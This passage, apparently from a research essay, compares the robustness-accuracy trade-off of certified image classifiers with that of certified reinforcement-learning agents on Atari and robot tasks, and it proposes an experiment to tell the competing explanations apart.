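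In the AD-CERT results at 2/255, the network gives correct labels that are provably unchangeable for 65.1 percent of images and mislabels 20.8 percent. A certification rate defined as it is for agents would also count any wrong labels that are provably unchangeable, so this classifier's rate would be somewhere between 65.1 and 85.9 percent. Most certified Atari agents have rates above this range, but at half the perturbation budget.

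Researchers can't easily calculate certified accuracy for an agent, because nobody knows the best action in most states. They would also have to decide whether an action almost as good as the best one counts as correct.

Certificates for classifiers also take more computation. Kaulen and colleagues allowed their verifier up to 1,000 seconds per image. At that rate, certifying every action in an episode of 1,000 steps could take more than 11 days. Quick bounds may miss some actions that a slower verifier could certify, so published certification rates may understate how robust the agents are.

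### The case that the trade-off is the same

On this view, classifiers and agents both lose performance when the task depends on details that a perturbation can hide. Pong with perturbations of size 1/255 is like MNIST, where a robust network can ignore such details and lose almost no performance. A small loss in an easy game is then weak evidence of how much agents would lose in harder tasks.

Agents do lose a lot of clean return when the task seems to require precision. Nakanishi and colleagues' robust SAC agents lost nearly half of theirs on HalfCheetah. The standard agent's fast gait is like the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' task because it brings a higher return only while the readings are accurate. In RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN's gain at 1/255 became a 16 percent loss at 3/255.

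Varying the settings of one method can also reveal a trade-off. Liang and colleagues trained ten WocaR-PPO agents with different weights on the worst-case value. As the return under attack rose, the clean return fell. This is more direct evidence than a comparison between methods, although chance differences between training runs can still affect individual agents' results.

Tests on robots suggest the same. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) studied autonomous driving, robot navigation and gesture recognition. They found that the loss in performance from adversarial training was an order of magnitude larger than the gain in robustness. However, gesture recognition is itself a classification task, and the robots did not train on provable bounds.

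The reported gains also fit this view if they come mostly from weak baselines. Robust training helps classifiers that have few training images, and an agent that has explored only part of its environment also has limited training data.

### The case that sequential decisions change it

The best argument that the trade-off differs is that an agent has some control over its own inputs. A classifier must label every image in the test set, including a cat that looks like a dog. An agent crossing a bridge can stay in the middle, where a small error in its position doesn't matter. Robust training encourages the agent to make its later decisions easier in this way.

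Certified agents sometimes gain return on robots that can fall, such as Hopper, possibly because they avoid difficult states. A classifier can't raise its accuracy by avoiding difficult images.

The results at 1/255 also support this view. At that budget, IBP reduced accuracy on TinyImageNet by 44 percent, while RADIAL-DQN lost little or no return in most measurements. Near-ties could explain part of the difference, since TinyImageNet labels are either right or wrong. But the Atari games are also easier to interpret, and these results can't separate the two explanations.

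*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) says that earlier work on control consistently improved robustness with minimal loss of clean performance. That summary is too favourable, given the losses on HalfCheetah. The paper also notes that there are few systematic tests of image classifiers trained by reinforcement learning. Such tests would show whether the learning algorithm affects the trade-off, because the images would stay the same and the classifier's choices would have no later consequences.

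The gain on Humanoid is the best evidence that certified robustness can raise unperturbed return. A robustness term improved the policy there, but the certificate is loose, so the result doesn't show that a tight guarantee would do the same. The evidence that sequential decisions weaken the trade-off is therefore stronger than the evidence that they reverse it.

### An observation that would separate them

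A decisive comparison would measure the classifier's loss of accuracy and the agent's loss of return on the same images. Researchers could choose a game with many levels and a standard agent that scores close to the maximum, then label frames with that agent's actions. They would train a certified classifier to predict the labels and a certified agent to play the game, using the same network, bounds and perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. They would then test both on new levels.

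If the trade-off is the same, the agent's clean return should fall along with the classifier's accuracy as the perturbation budget grows. If sequential decisions make the trade-off smaller, the agent might keep almost all its return even as the classifier drops from 95 to 80 percent accuracy.

Letting the classifier play the game would help explain the second result. If it also earned a high return, most of its wrong labels must have been mistakes between similar actions, with little effect on return. If it played badly while the certified agent played well, the agent must have learned to act differently, perhaps by avoiding states where small perturbations matter.
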